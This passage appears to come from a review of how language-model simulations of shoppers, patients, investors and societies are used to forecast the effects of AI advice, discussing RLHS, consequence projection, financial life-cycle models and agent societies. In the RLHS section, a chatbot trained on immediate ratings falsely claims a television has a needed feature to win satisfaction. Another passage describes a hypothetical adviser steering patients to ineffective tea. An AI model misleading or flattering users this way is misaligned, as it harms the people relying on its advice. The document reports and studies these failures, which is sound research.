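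*Customer-R1* (2025), which trains models to imitate individual shoppers, uses the usual measure of accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it matches the shopper's action. If the shopper types something, the model has to predict the right box and the exact words. A model that predicted "running shoes" when the shopper typed "trainers for running" would be wrong, although the difference might not affect what the shopper bought. *Customer-R1* therefore also scores whether the model correctly predicts if a session ends with a click to purchase or with the shopper leaving.

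That second score matters because purchases are rare. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset that combines shopping records with shoppers' profiles and their reasons for acting, classifies the clicks in 527 sessions. About 21% were on reviews and only 6% were to purchase. A model that never predicted a purchase but predicted all the other clicks correctly would be right about 94% of the time and useless for forecasting sales. Similarly, a simulator of patients could predict most of an ordinary day correctly but miss a patient's decision to stop taking their medicine.

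As with Centaur, predicting one action at a time is easier than simulating a whole session. A model that predicted each action with 90% accuracy and independent errors would reproduce all 11 actions of a typical *OPeRA* session only 31% of the time. It could still reach the right purchase through different actions, but small early errors could also lead it to a different product.

Unlike the UK trial's results, these records don't depend on what people remember or admit. But they show how people shop without an adviser. To test forecasts of the effect of advice, researchers would need similar records from shoppers randomly assigned to receive advice or not.

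### Simulated people who contradict their own profiles

A developer might try to use the intention–behaviour gap by surveying simulated patients and then observing how the sceptical ones respond to an adviser. This works only if a simulated patient's survey answers are related to how that patient behaves later.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this with nine open models. They asked each simulated person for an opinion on a topic such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and measured how open the person was to changing their mind. They then paired the simulated people for conversations, and another language model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

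The broad patterns looked right. With Gemma 3 12B, the model examined most closely, average agreement fell from 3.76 between people with identical opinions to 1.90 between people with opposite ones. Five of the nine models passed the test for this pattern. More open pairs also agreed more, and seven models passed the test for that.

The models did much worse on four more detailed tests, and at most one model passed each. Two simulated people who both strongly liked something reached an average agreement of 4.8, but two who both strongly disliked it reached only about 2.6. Telling simulated people to take a firm stance made them agree slightly more with opponents. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the least open pairs agreed the most. If simulated patients behave the same way, the ones a developer selected as stubborn could be the easiest to persuade.

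Mooney and colleagues compared the models with theories of how people behave, not with real people having the same conversations. All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

Real people aren't fully consistent either, and a simulation can make people too consistent, as in Li and Ji's climate experiment. Their result may differ from Mooney and colleagues' because of what information the model was given. Li and Ji's most consistent simulated people reasoned from their values and beliefs to their behaviour, while Mooney and colleagues surveyed each simulated person separately from the conversation. A developer could therefore make simulated patients look more or less consistent by changing how much of their earlier answers the model is given. To choose the right amount, the developer would have to measure how closely real patients'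 actions follow their intentions.

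## Simulating what happens after advice is followed

Even if a simulator correctly predicts that a patient will take the tablets, the developer still needs to know what the tablets will do. A developer can have a language model write the outcome, calculate it with an explicit model of a body or a market, or take it from a trial in which real people received similar advice.

### Judging a purchase in hindsight

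Liang and colleagues trained chatbots that help people choose what to buy. If people rate such a chatbot right after the conversation, it can earn a high rating by making them too optimistic. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rating comes after a simulated outcome.

In the main experiment, a customer who needs one particular feature chooses between three products, such as televisions. Only the chatbot can see a table of every product's features. Llama 3.1 70B simulates the customer, who questions the chatbot, decides what to buy, if anything, and then learns from a simulated outcome whether the purchase has the feature. The customer does this at two shops and picks the one that served them better. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons, and another on comparisons made before the customer learned the outcome.

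They also scored how well each customer really did:

> bought nothing: benefit = 0
>
> bought a product without the feature: benefit = −1
>
> bought a product with the feature: benefit = (lowest price of any product with the feature) / (price paid)

If two televisions have the right resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television and wrongly said it had the resolution the customer needed, though the table gave no resolution for that model. The chatbot trained in hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

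Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of training on 200 people. The rows for simulated customers and for people come from different chatbots, so figures can only be compared across columns within the same row.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
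| People: satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can make an adviser more honest with real people, and that immediate satisfaction is a poor training signal.

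The experiment is much weaker evidence that a language model can predict the consequences of advice. Participants did not spend their own money or take a television home. They learned their "outcome" by reading whether the product had a feature the experimenters had told them to want. The correct answer was already in the product table, unlike a real consequence such as a patient's blood pressure next month, which can't be looked up in advance.

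Liang and colleagues also checked whether Llama behaved like a human customer. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, since a model that agreed with the majority in only three-quarters of all such scenarios would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also hides minority responses, because the model counts as matching whether 16 people or all 30 preferred that shop.

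### Projecting advice through society

Advice about a company or a public policy can set off a long chain of events. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out such chains so that an adviser could correct itself before answering.

The adviser drafts a reply. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, lists events that might follow if someone acted on it, then events that might follow from those, and so on. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years. The process stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely. The system then picks the most likely and serious events, names the groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners, and describes what each group might experience. The adviser uses these projections to revise its reply. Sun and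 colleagues also trained advisers on the revised replies, so that they would give safer answers without running the projection each time.

Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts to test foresight, including some that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. A language model then drafted possible long-term consequences, and human annotators checked whether the reasoning led to a plausible harm before choosing the final label. Sun and colleagues report an improvement of more than 20% in recognising the harmful prompts.

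They also compared the revised replies with those from other methods on three existing sets of safety prompts, with GPT-4o choosing the better reply. Their method won more than 70% of comparisons on average against the strongest alternatives. It won 92–99% on AdvBench, which consists of openly harmful requests, but only 50–54% on WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the request. Recognising an openly harmful request takes little foresight, so the high scores on AdvBench are weak evidence that the method predicts long-term consequences.

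Sun and colleagues compared a projection with real events only once. They wrote a prompt in which a car engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine to pass them, as Volkswagen's did. The adviser's first reply helped with the request. The projection then listed an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised reply warned against the plan. The prompt left out names and dates, but the scandal almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model could have recognised it from the description. The comparison also can't show how often the method raises false alarms, because it included only a plan known to have ended badly and none that turned out well.

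Long chains are also less probable than they look. If each of four events has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 24% chance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this uncertainty. They also found that 72% of the errors in the projections were causal, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. These errors matter because a forecast of consequences has to get causation right.

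### When similar models write the advice, the consequences and the verdict

In some of these comparisons, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the advice and its consequences, and the larger GPT-4o judged the result. This test is circular because an error shared by both models can go undetected at every stage.

Suppose an adviser gives harmful advice to 10% of 10,000 patients. A second model writes the consequences and misses the harm in 10% of those cases, and a third model judges the results and misses 10% of the remaining cases. If the models' mistakes are independent, the harm to 10 patients goes undetected. If all three models make the same mistakes because they learned them from the same text, the harm to all 1,000 could go undetected. The real number is probably between these, and a developer can't find it by running more simulations. Using models from different companies should help a little, but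 those models learn from much of the same text.

RLHS removes one kind of circularity because the model that generates the outcome doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot can't get a better outcome by describing a product more warmly. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even when the outcome model is inaccurate. They tested this by using a small chatbot's own underlying model to generate the outcomes. Customers still benefited, but less than when the larger model generated them (0.12 compared with 0.18).

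However, an adviser also influences what people do, and it can steer them towards actions whose results the outcome model overrates. Suppose the models wrongly predict that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure as much as tablets do, and simulated patients prefer the tea. Training on these outcomes would teach the adviser to recommend tea. With each round of training, the simulated results would improve while more real patients went untreated.

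Circular simulations can still be useful for finding risks. If a projection includes a possible interaction between a new tablet and ibuprofen, a pharmacist can check whether it is real. But it would be a mistake for the developer to count the projected harms and treat the total as a forecast.

### Feeding advice through a model of a lifetime

For some kinds of advice, researchers already have equations for what happens next. Economists use *life-cycle models* to calculate how a person's wealth changes over the years as their pay, job and investment returns change. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used one to calculate what would happen to people who followed an AI's financial advice for life.

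They also used messages from real people instead of having a language model play the person asking. They recruited 1,000 American adults and had each write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After checking for AI-written and overly vague answers, they kept 952 people's messages. The messages were often short, with descriptions of finances averaging 43 words, and only about a third of people mentioned a dollar amount.

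Each of 1,000 simulated people starts at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Every simulated year, the program draws a message written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gives advice in response, and a smaller model turns the advice into dollar amounts. The life-cycle model then draws the year's events at random, including any job loss, pay change and investment returns, using probabilities estimated from American data.

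In the paper's example, a simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810, or $62,223 after tax, and has $24,380 saved. The program draws a message from a 25-year-old who wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The smaller model translates this into spending $44,378 and putting $5,400 into bonds and $12,445 into a diversified share fund. The model then adds about $1,100 in returns and raises the person's salary to $73,016 before the next year begins.

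#### Where the advice leads

Simulated people who followed the advice typically retired with more than $1 million, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. By comparison, around 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000, according to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, a Stanford summary (Blumberg, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results to GPT-5.2.

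The gap between simulated and real savings isn't the effect of the advice, because the simulated people have followed it perfectly since they were 22, while the real ones have lived with debts, children and years of their own decisions. The life-cycle model doesn't allow borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in people's messages. Choukhmane and colleagues also applied the advice for a single year to each person's actual finances. That raised the proportion of people who owned shares by only about 5–10 percentage points, and the average proportion of their money in shares by about 5 points.

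An explicit model is especially good for comparing groups, because researchers can hold luck constant, which no trial on people could do. Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using only the messages that one group had written, with the same job losses and market returns each time.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60, compared with everyone else's messages | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
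| People who got any of five financial questions wrong | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in shares |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower savings |
| Women | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in shares |

To learn why women's messages led to less wealth, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, the recommended proportion of diversified shares differed between men and women by a total of 1.50 percentage points. Of this, 0.96 points came from differences in what men and women wrote, which a test using one standard message for everyone would have missed. The other 0.54 points came from GPT-5.2 responding differently to the same message when the label changed.

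More wealth isn't always a better outcome, though. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and the AI had them cut their spending by a similar percentage, even when they had plenty of savings. In over 98% of cases, it also recommended that retired people withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that such advice would suit someone with a *discount factor* of 1.034, meaning someone who values next year's well-being about 3% more than this year's, which few people do. A developer who trained an adviser to maximise wealth at 60 would reward it for making people needlessly frugal. With a detailed prompt written by the researchers, the discount factor fell to a more ordinary 0.99 and spending after a job loss fell less.

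#### The assumption of perfect adherence

The simulated people do exactly what the AI recommends every year, up to 68 times in a row. Choukhmane and colleagues say they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. In the UK trial of personal advice, about a quarter of people said they hadn't followed advice from a single conversation. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes Choukhmane as saying that we know very little about whether people act on financial advice from AI.

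A developer can't correct for this by multiplying the final wealth by an adherence rate, because it matters when people follow the advice. Suppose an adviser tells people to invest $10,000 at the end of every year for 40 years, at a return of 5% above inflation. Three people respond differently:

| | Years followed | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice throughout | 40 | $1,208,000 |
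| Ignores it for the first 10 years | 30 | $664,000 |
| Stops investing for the last 10 years | 30 | $1,082,000 |

Two of them have the same adherence rate, 75%, but one ends up with over $400,000 more. If younger people are less likely to follow the advice, as seems plausible for saving, a forecast based on the average adherence rate will be too optimistic.

Adherence can also change which advice is best. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the AI's high savings targets might partly make up for people's tendency to fall short. If people save only three-quarters of what an adviser recommends, the adviser should recommend 20% to someone who ought to save 15% of their income. In a simulation that assumes perfect adherence, that advice would look like a mistake.

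Once someone has measured how closely people actually follow the advice, it is easy to add that to an explicit model. The model's other assumptions are also easy to inspect and change. A critic who expects lower investment returns can change one number and run the model again, but nobody can find the assumed return in a language model's story about somebody's retirement. However, few kinds of advice have such a model. Doctors have formulas linking blood pressure to stroke risk, but there are no comparable equations for whether to leave a partner or how to run a small restaurant.

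### An AI mentor and real profits

Without equations, researchers can give people the advice and measure what happens. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) did this with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. They randomly gave half the owners a GPT-4 mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers then asked about revenue and profits four times over two months and combined the answers into one measure of performance.

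On average, the mentor made little difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, and it was closer to zero when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values more strictly. But they had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those below it.

| Business before the trial | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profits |
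|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |

The interval for the stronger businesses includes zero, so their gain is uncertain. The evidence is better for the loss among weaker businesses and for the difference between the two groups (p = 0.013). The owners reported all the figures themselves, and two months may be too soon to tell whether a price cut or an advertisement pays off.

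#### The same advice with different results

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the WhatsApp messages. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar numbers of questions on similar topics, and each group received more than 20 suggestions per person on average. A statistical model trained to predict an owner's group did no better than guessing, whether it used the owner's questions or the mentor's answers.

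The groups used the suggestions differently. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the mentor mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the mentor raised this by about 12 percentage points. Cutting prices loses money unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners tended to describe changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

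This explanation is less certain than the effects, because the researchers found it by exploring the data afterwards. In another version of the paper, Otis and colleagues reported that the weaker owners did worse because they had sought help with harder tasks. Their later summary, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), again points to the choice of advice, saying that weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading suggestions.

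If the owners' choice of advice explains the result, the trial would have been very hard to simulate. Even a perfect simulation of the conversations could have shown no difference between the groups. A measure of adherence might also have missed the difference, since both groups acted on some of the advice. The simulator would have had to predict which few of about two dozen suggestions each owner would pick, and then how customers in that owner's part of Kenya would respond.

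A language model might even have predicted the opposite result. Earlier experiments, mostly on writing and office work, had found that AI helped weaker workers most, and a model trained on reports of those experiments could easily have predicted the same for business owners. Newer AI advisers are much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023 and might do less harm, for example by asking about costs before suggesting a discount, but testing that would require another trial.

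#### Reusing the results of a trial

A developer can put measured effects like these into a simulation. If another programme offered a similar mentor to a group in which 70% of businesses fell into the weaker category, and the Kenyan effects applied, the average effect would be 0.7 × (−8%) + 0.3 × 15%, or about −1%. In an equally divided group, it would be +3.5%. The simulator then has to predict only who will use the mentor, not how the market will respond.

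This works only if the advice and the people resemble those in the trial. Otis and colleagues also planned to check whether the effects differed by sex or earlier ChatGPT use, and found no difference for either. A developer who planned only those two checks would have concluded that the mentor was harmless.

### How predictable individual lives are

Otis and colleagues could tell from past performance which group of owners was likely to lose money, but not which owners in that group would. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tested how well they could predict what would happen to particular people using far more data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, reports the results.

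The challenge used a study that had followed several thousand American families since a child's birth. Teams received almost 13,000 variables about the families, collected up to the child's ninth birthday or so, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families so that the teams could train their models, and kept back others for the test. They scored each entry by how far it improved on predicting the average for everyone:

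> R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average. Across 160 teams, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. The best entries were only a little better than a simple regression with four variables that the organisers had chosen.

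The teams used many different methods and made similar errors, which suggests that their accuracy was limited mostly by the data. Some of what happened to the families between the two ages, such as a death or a factory closing, couldn't have been in the data. Other forecasts could be more accurate. An interview might reveal things the questionnaires missed, and a patient's blood pressure next month should be easier to predict than an eviction six years away. But a developer who claims that a simulator can predict how one patient's life will go should have to explain why it does so much better than 160 teams that had thousands of facts and real outcomes to learn from.

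#### Averages and individuals

A group's average outcome can be predictable even when each person's outcome isn't. Suppose a health score has a standard deviation of 10, and a simulator predicts it with an R² of 0.2 and no overall bias. Its typical error for one patient is √0.8 × 10, or about 9 points. For the average of 1,000 patients, the error from individual luck is about 0.3 points, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If the simulator were biased, averaging would not remove the bias.

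The effect of advice can be easier to predict than the outcome itself. If an eviction lowers a patient's health score by 15 points with or without the adviser's help, that drop cancels out when the developer subtracts one outcome from the other. The challenge therefore doesn't rule out accurate forecasts of treatment effects, but it didn't test them either, since no team had to predict what would happen if a family did something differently.

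If known facts explain only 5% of the variation in an outcome, a realistic simulation of a thousand patients with the same profile should show very different outcomes over the year. Language models may well make these outcomes too similar, as they do with survey answers, and leave out most of the rare harms, even if each simulated story is believable.

A developer could still learn that an adviser will probably harm about 75 of every 1,000 patients like these, without knowing which ones. That is enough to decide whether to release the adviser. To protect the 75, the developer needs a sign, visible beforehand, of who is at risk, as past performance was in Kenya.

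## Societies of simulated agents

A successful adviser advises millions of people, and what they do changes the conditions each of them faces. Suppose 20,000 drivers commute into a city. They all use the main road, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 1,000 cars on it, so each trip takes 40 minutes. A back road takes 30 minutes plus one minute for every 500 cars, and nobody uses it until an AI adviser starts recommending it.

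| Drivers who take the back road | Time on the back road | Time on the main road | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 32 minutes | 39 minutes | 38.7 minutes |
| 5,000 | 40 minutes | 35 minutes | 36.3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

The first driver to follow the advice saves ten minutes. If 10,000 drivers follow it, they each lose ten minutes, the 10,000 who ignore it each save ten, and the average journey is as long as before. A simulator that treated drivers separately would instead predict a ten-minute saving for each driver who followed the advice. A trial on real drivers could mislead the developer too. If 1,000 drivers took the back road, their journeys would be seven minutes shorter than everyone else's, and the advice would look like a success.

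People also affect one another by talking. A patient who develops a cough on a new tablet may discourage three friends from taking it. To forecast such effects, a developer needs an *agent society*, a group of many simulated people who interact over time in a shared environment. *GATSim* (2025), for example, applies the idea to travel in cities.

### How an agent society works

Researchers have simulated societies since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling showed how segregated neighbourhoods could emerge from simple rules about whom people will live beside. In these *agent-based models*, the researcher writes the rule that each simulated person, or agent, follows. Newer simulations use a language model to generate each agent's actions instead.

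Each agent starts with a profile, a persona prompt that the researcher writes by hand, generates with a model or takes from real data. It also has a memory. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes the influential design from the 2023 town of generative agents. The program stores an agent's experiences as text and retrieves the relevant ones when the agent has to act. The model also draws broader conclusions from the experiences, called reflections, and uses them to make plans. For example, a driver's memory might include a 50-minute journey on Tuesday. The driver might conclude that the adviser's shortcuts no longer save time and plan to take the main road tomorrow.

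The environment keeps track of what the agents share, such as the number of cars on each road. In each round, the program runs two steps:

> agent's action = model(profile, relevant memories, plan, what the agent observes)
>
> next state of the environment = update rule(current state, all the agents' actions)

Agents can also send messages, which the recipients may remember later. The program logs every action so that the researcher can calculate statistics such as the average journey time each day.

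The update rule is often ordinary code. In the driving example, it would be the two formulas for travel time, and an error in either would make the forecast wrong even if the simulated drivers behaved exactly like real ones.

### From a town of 25 to a million accounts

Joon Sung Park, who later led the study of twins built from interviews, created the 2023 town with colleagues. It resembled the computer game The Sims and had 25 residents, who made daily plans, formed relationships and passed on news. According to *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the researchers interviewed the residents about themselves, their memories and their plans, and human judges rated how believable the answers were. The researchers also tracked how information and friendships spread, but they had no real town to compare the results with. The experiment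 showed that simulated people could behave coherently for some time, which was new, but it couldn't show that real people would have done the same things.

AgentSociety simulates more than 10,000 agents and five million interactions, including those with one another and with a simulated environment. Its creators have used it to study polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that AgentSociety's creators evaluate it against social indicators and surveys, such as the General Social Survey. Matching a survey doesn't show what the simulated population would do if a government started paying everyone a basic income.

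CAMEL-AI's *OASIS* (2024) describes a social media simulator that can run up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. Agents can follow accounts and comment on posts, and a recommendation system chooses what they see. The developers compared the spread of simulated messages with real data, and report that the simulation reproduced real trends in how many people a message reached and how long the chains of sharing became. Their evidence on group polarisation was that the results resembled earlier findings in social research.

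They also tested the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike leads other people to react the same way. The simulated users showed the effect more strongly than people do, which fits other evidence that simulated people are too easily influenced. If a developer released an adviser into this society, one bad early review might put off far more simulated patients than real ones.

Concordia is a toolkit for building agent societies, so it has no single set of results to compare with human data. *ABSClaw* (2026) describes it as providing reusable parts for agents, environments and *game masters*. A game master determines what happens when an agent tries to do something, much as the person running a role-playing game does. If a language model is the game master, the simulated consequences of advice are again only what is plausible according to the model, and whoever builds the society has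 to check them.

### A cooperation game with human results

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with people in much more detail. It uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by being selfish but everyone does badly if all are selfish.

In each round, every player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all of the player's neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything.

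The human results came from an earlier experiment. The experimenters placed 625 people on a grid, where each had 4 neighbours, and 604 people in an irregular network, where each had between 2 and 16. Theory predicted more cooperation in the irregular network, but people cooperated about equally in both. In a control condition, the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced the people with language models and kept the same networks and payoffs. Before each choice, the prompt described what the agent's neighbours had done in the last round and how much they had earned. The researchers labelled the two options green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise a famous game.

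Nine open models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its overall cooperation on the grid was closest to people's. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had, and was again similar on the two networks. The match on the grid is partly a result of choosing the closest of nine models. The irregular network is a fairer test because it wasn't used to choose the model.

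The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated, and how much that share varied from player to player.

| | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Irregular network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
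| Irregular network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

The averages were off by 4 to 9 percentage points. The simulated players were much too alike in three of the four conditions, where the standard-deviation ratio was between 0.22 and 0.43. Giving the agents different personas or varying how randomly the model answered made little difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also checked a second model, Qwen 3, which had the same fault.

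They also compared the simulation with a population of identical coin-flippers, who cooperated at random at the average human rate and so differed from one another only by luck. Even so, the coin-flippers' distribution of cooperation rates was closer to the human one than Llama 4's was in the irregular network and the reshuffled grid, though they had the advantage of starting from the true average. Llama 4's distribution was closer in the reshuffled irregular network.

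The largest mismatch was in how players responded to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and this relationship depended on what they had done in the previous round. Llama 4's responses were often steeper and nonlinear. On the grid, simulated players who had just defected responded in the opposite direction from people. For players who had just cooperated, the simulated chance of cooperating again was typically off by about 40 percentage points.

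Some of the human participants may have been playing more or less at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players. This didn't give the agents human reasons for acting, but cooperation in both fixed networks then rose and fell more as it had among the human participants. On the grid, the typical error after cooperating fell from about 40 points to 26, which is still large.

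### How the wrong people produce the right total

Errors in individual behaviour can cancel out in a total. Suppose that, of 1,000 real people, the same 400 cooperate in every round and the other 600 never do. If each simulated person instead cooperates 40% of the time, the simulated total will be about the same as the real one in every round.

Now an adviser starts encouraging people to cooperate. This raises the chance of cooperating by 20 percentage points for anyone who is undecided and has no effect on anyone else. All 1,000 simulated people are undecided, so the simulation predicts that 600 will cooperate. The real people have all made up their minds, so the real number stays at 400. Nobody could have found this error from the old totals, because both populations produced them equally well.

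Agent-based models have long had the problem that different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that many researchers overlook this problem when they show that their agents are believable, or that the simulated society reproduces a known pattern, and then use the simulation to explore situations nobody has observed. Exploring those situations requires agents that respond to a change for roughly the reasons people would.

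Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues think matching totals may still be informative for forecasting a total under conditions close to those already tested. New advice changes the conditions, so a developer also needs evidence about who responds and why.

### Populations calibrated on responses to policy

One way to improve a simulated population is to adjust it until it fits how people responded to past policies. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) tried this in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, using the COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite played ten personas with different nationalities, jobs and attitudes to risk. The personas didn't interact, so they didn't form a society.

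For each date, the prompt gave a persona the strictness of the country's policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The model returned the probability that the persona would do each of six things, such as go to work or use public transport. Koaik and colleagues averaged the ten answers and converted the averages into predicted changes in movement:

> predicted change = a × (average probability) + b

They fitted *a* and *b* separately for each activity, using Google's records of people's movements from April 2020 to March 2021. They then tested the predictions on data from October 2021 onwards. The table compares the predictions' typical errors with those of gradient boosting, a standard statistical method. Errors are in percentage points of change from movement before the pandemic.

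| | Gradient boosting | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Time at home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| **Average** | **32.5** | **25.8** |

Koaik and colleagues report that the simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than gradient boosting's. But the simulation was more accurate on only three of the six activities, and its lower average depends on workplaces, where gradient boosting did very badly. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error is 29.4 and gradient boosting's is 24.9. Koaik and colleagues suggest that simulation helps with deliberate decisions, while routine behaviour is easier to predict from past records. That is plausible, but ten test dates are very little evidence for a general rule.

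Most of the accuracy came from the calibration, without which the average error was 78.3. Using one persona instead of ten raised the error to 32.2, about the same as gradient boosting's, so the variety of personas helped. Data from the later period was kept out of the fitting, but Gemini was trained after these events and the prompts included the date, so it could have used what it had already learned about the pandemic.

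Koaik and colleagues also simulated different policies for 15 April 2020. With the actual strictness of 90, the model predicted that 93% of people would stay at home. At 60 it predicted 73%, and at 100 it predicted 95%. They could judge these predictions only by plausibility, because nobody knows what people would have done under the other policies. The date also fell within the period they had used to calibrate the model. Developers need this kind of forecast, in which only the advice changes, but it was the least well tested in the study.

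### Rebuilding a real network

In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) simulated people who do influence one another. They reconstructed two Twitter networks from records of who mentioned whom, one of about 700 people discussing COVID-19 and the other of about 500 discussing the 2020 US election.

A language model rated each user's opinion each day from −1 to 1, based on how positive or negative their tweets were that day. Berjawi and colleagues used the first 70% of the period to describe each user's style of argument, emotions, position in the network and stubbornness. They measured stubbornness by how well a user's next opinion followed from their own last one rather than from their neighbours' average.

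The simulation then ran through the remaining 30% of the period without any new tweets. At each step, Mistral-7B, a small open model, was given a user's description, their history and their neighbours' simulated opinions, and returned a new opinion. Berjawi and colleagues compared the results with four mathematical models of opinion. The best of these, the Hegselmann–Krause model, moves each person's opinion to the average opinion of neighbours who already hold similar views.

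| Average error in a person's opinion | COVID-19 | US election |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, full version | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| Without neighbours' opinions and posts | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Without memory | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| Without the description of the person | 0.380 | 0.299 |
| Hegselmann–Krause model | 0.309 | 0.312 |

The full version had half the error of the best mathematical model. It also came closer to the real spread of opinion, avoiding the complete agreement that simpler models often produce. Its advantage was smaller in matching the whole distribution of opinions, and those results varied considerably between runs.

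One setting of the Hegselmann–Krause model amounts to predicting that nobody's opinion will change. That setting had an error of 0.371 in the election network, so the language model was clearly doing more than repeating each person's last opinion. Berjawi and colleagues chose the settings for all the models by looking at the held-out period, which normally makes results look better than they are. This probably mattered little here, because even Mistral-7B's worst setting had an error of only 0.177 in the election network.

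Mistral-7B also beat the mathematical models when it had no information about a user's neighbours, so much of its advantage came from information about the individual, although information about neighbours helped too. This result is encouraging for anyone with years of data on their users, but it doesn't help a developer whose patients have never posted anything.

The measure of opinion is rough. Someone who angrily defends vaccines may get a negative score, which looks like opposition. The network also stayed fixed, although real users follow and unfollow people. Berjawi and colleagues suggest using the method to evaluate information campaigns before launching them, but they tested it only on what happened without a campaign. The held-out tweets can't show whether the simulated users would react realistically to a new adviser in the network.

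### How much variety a society needs
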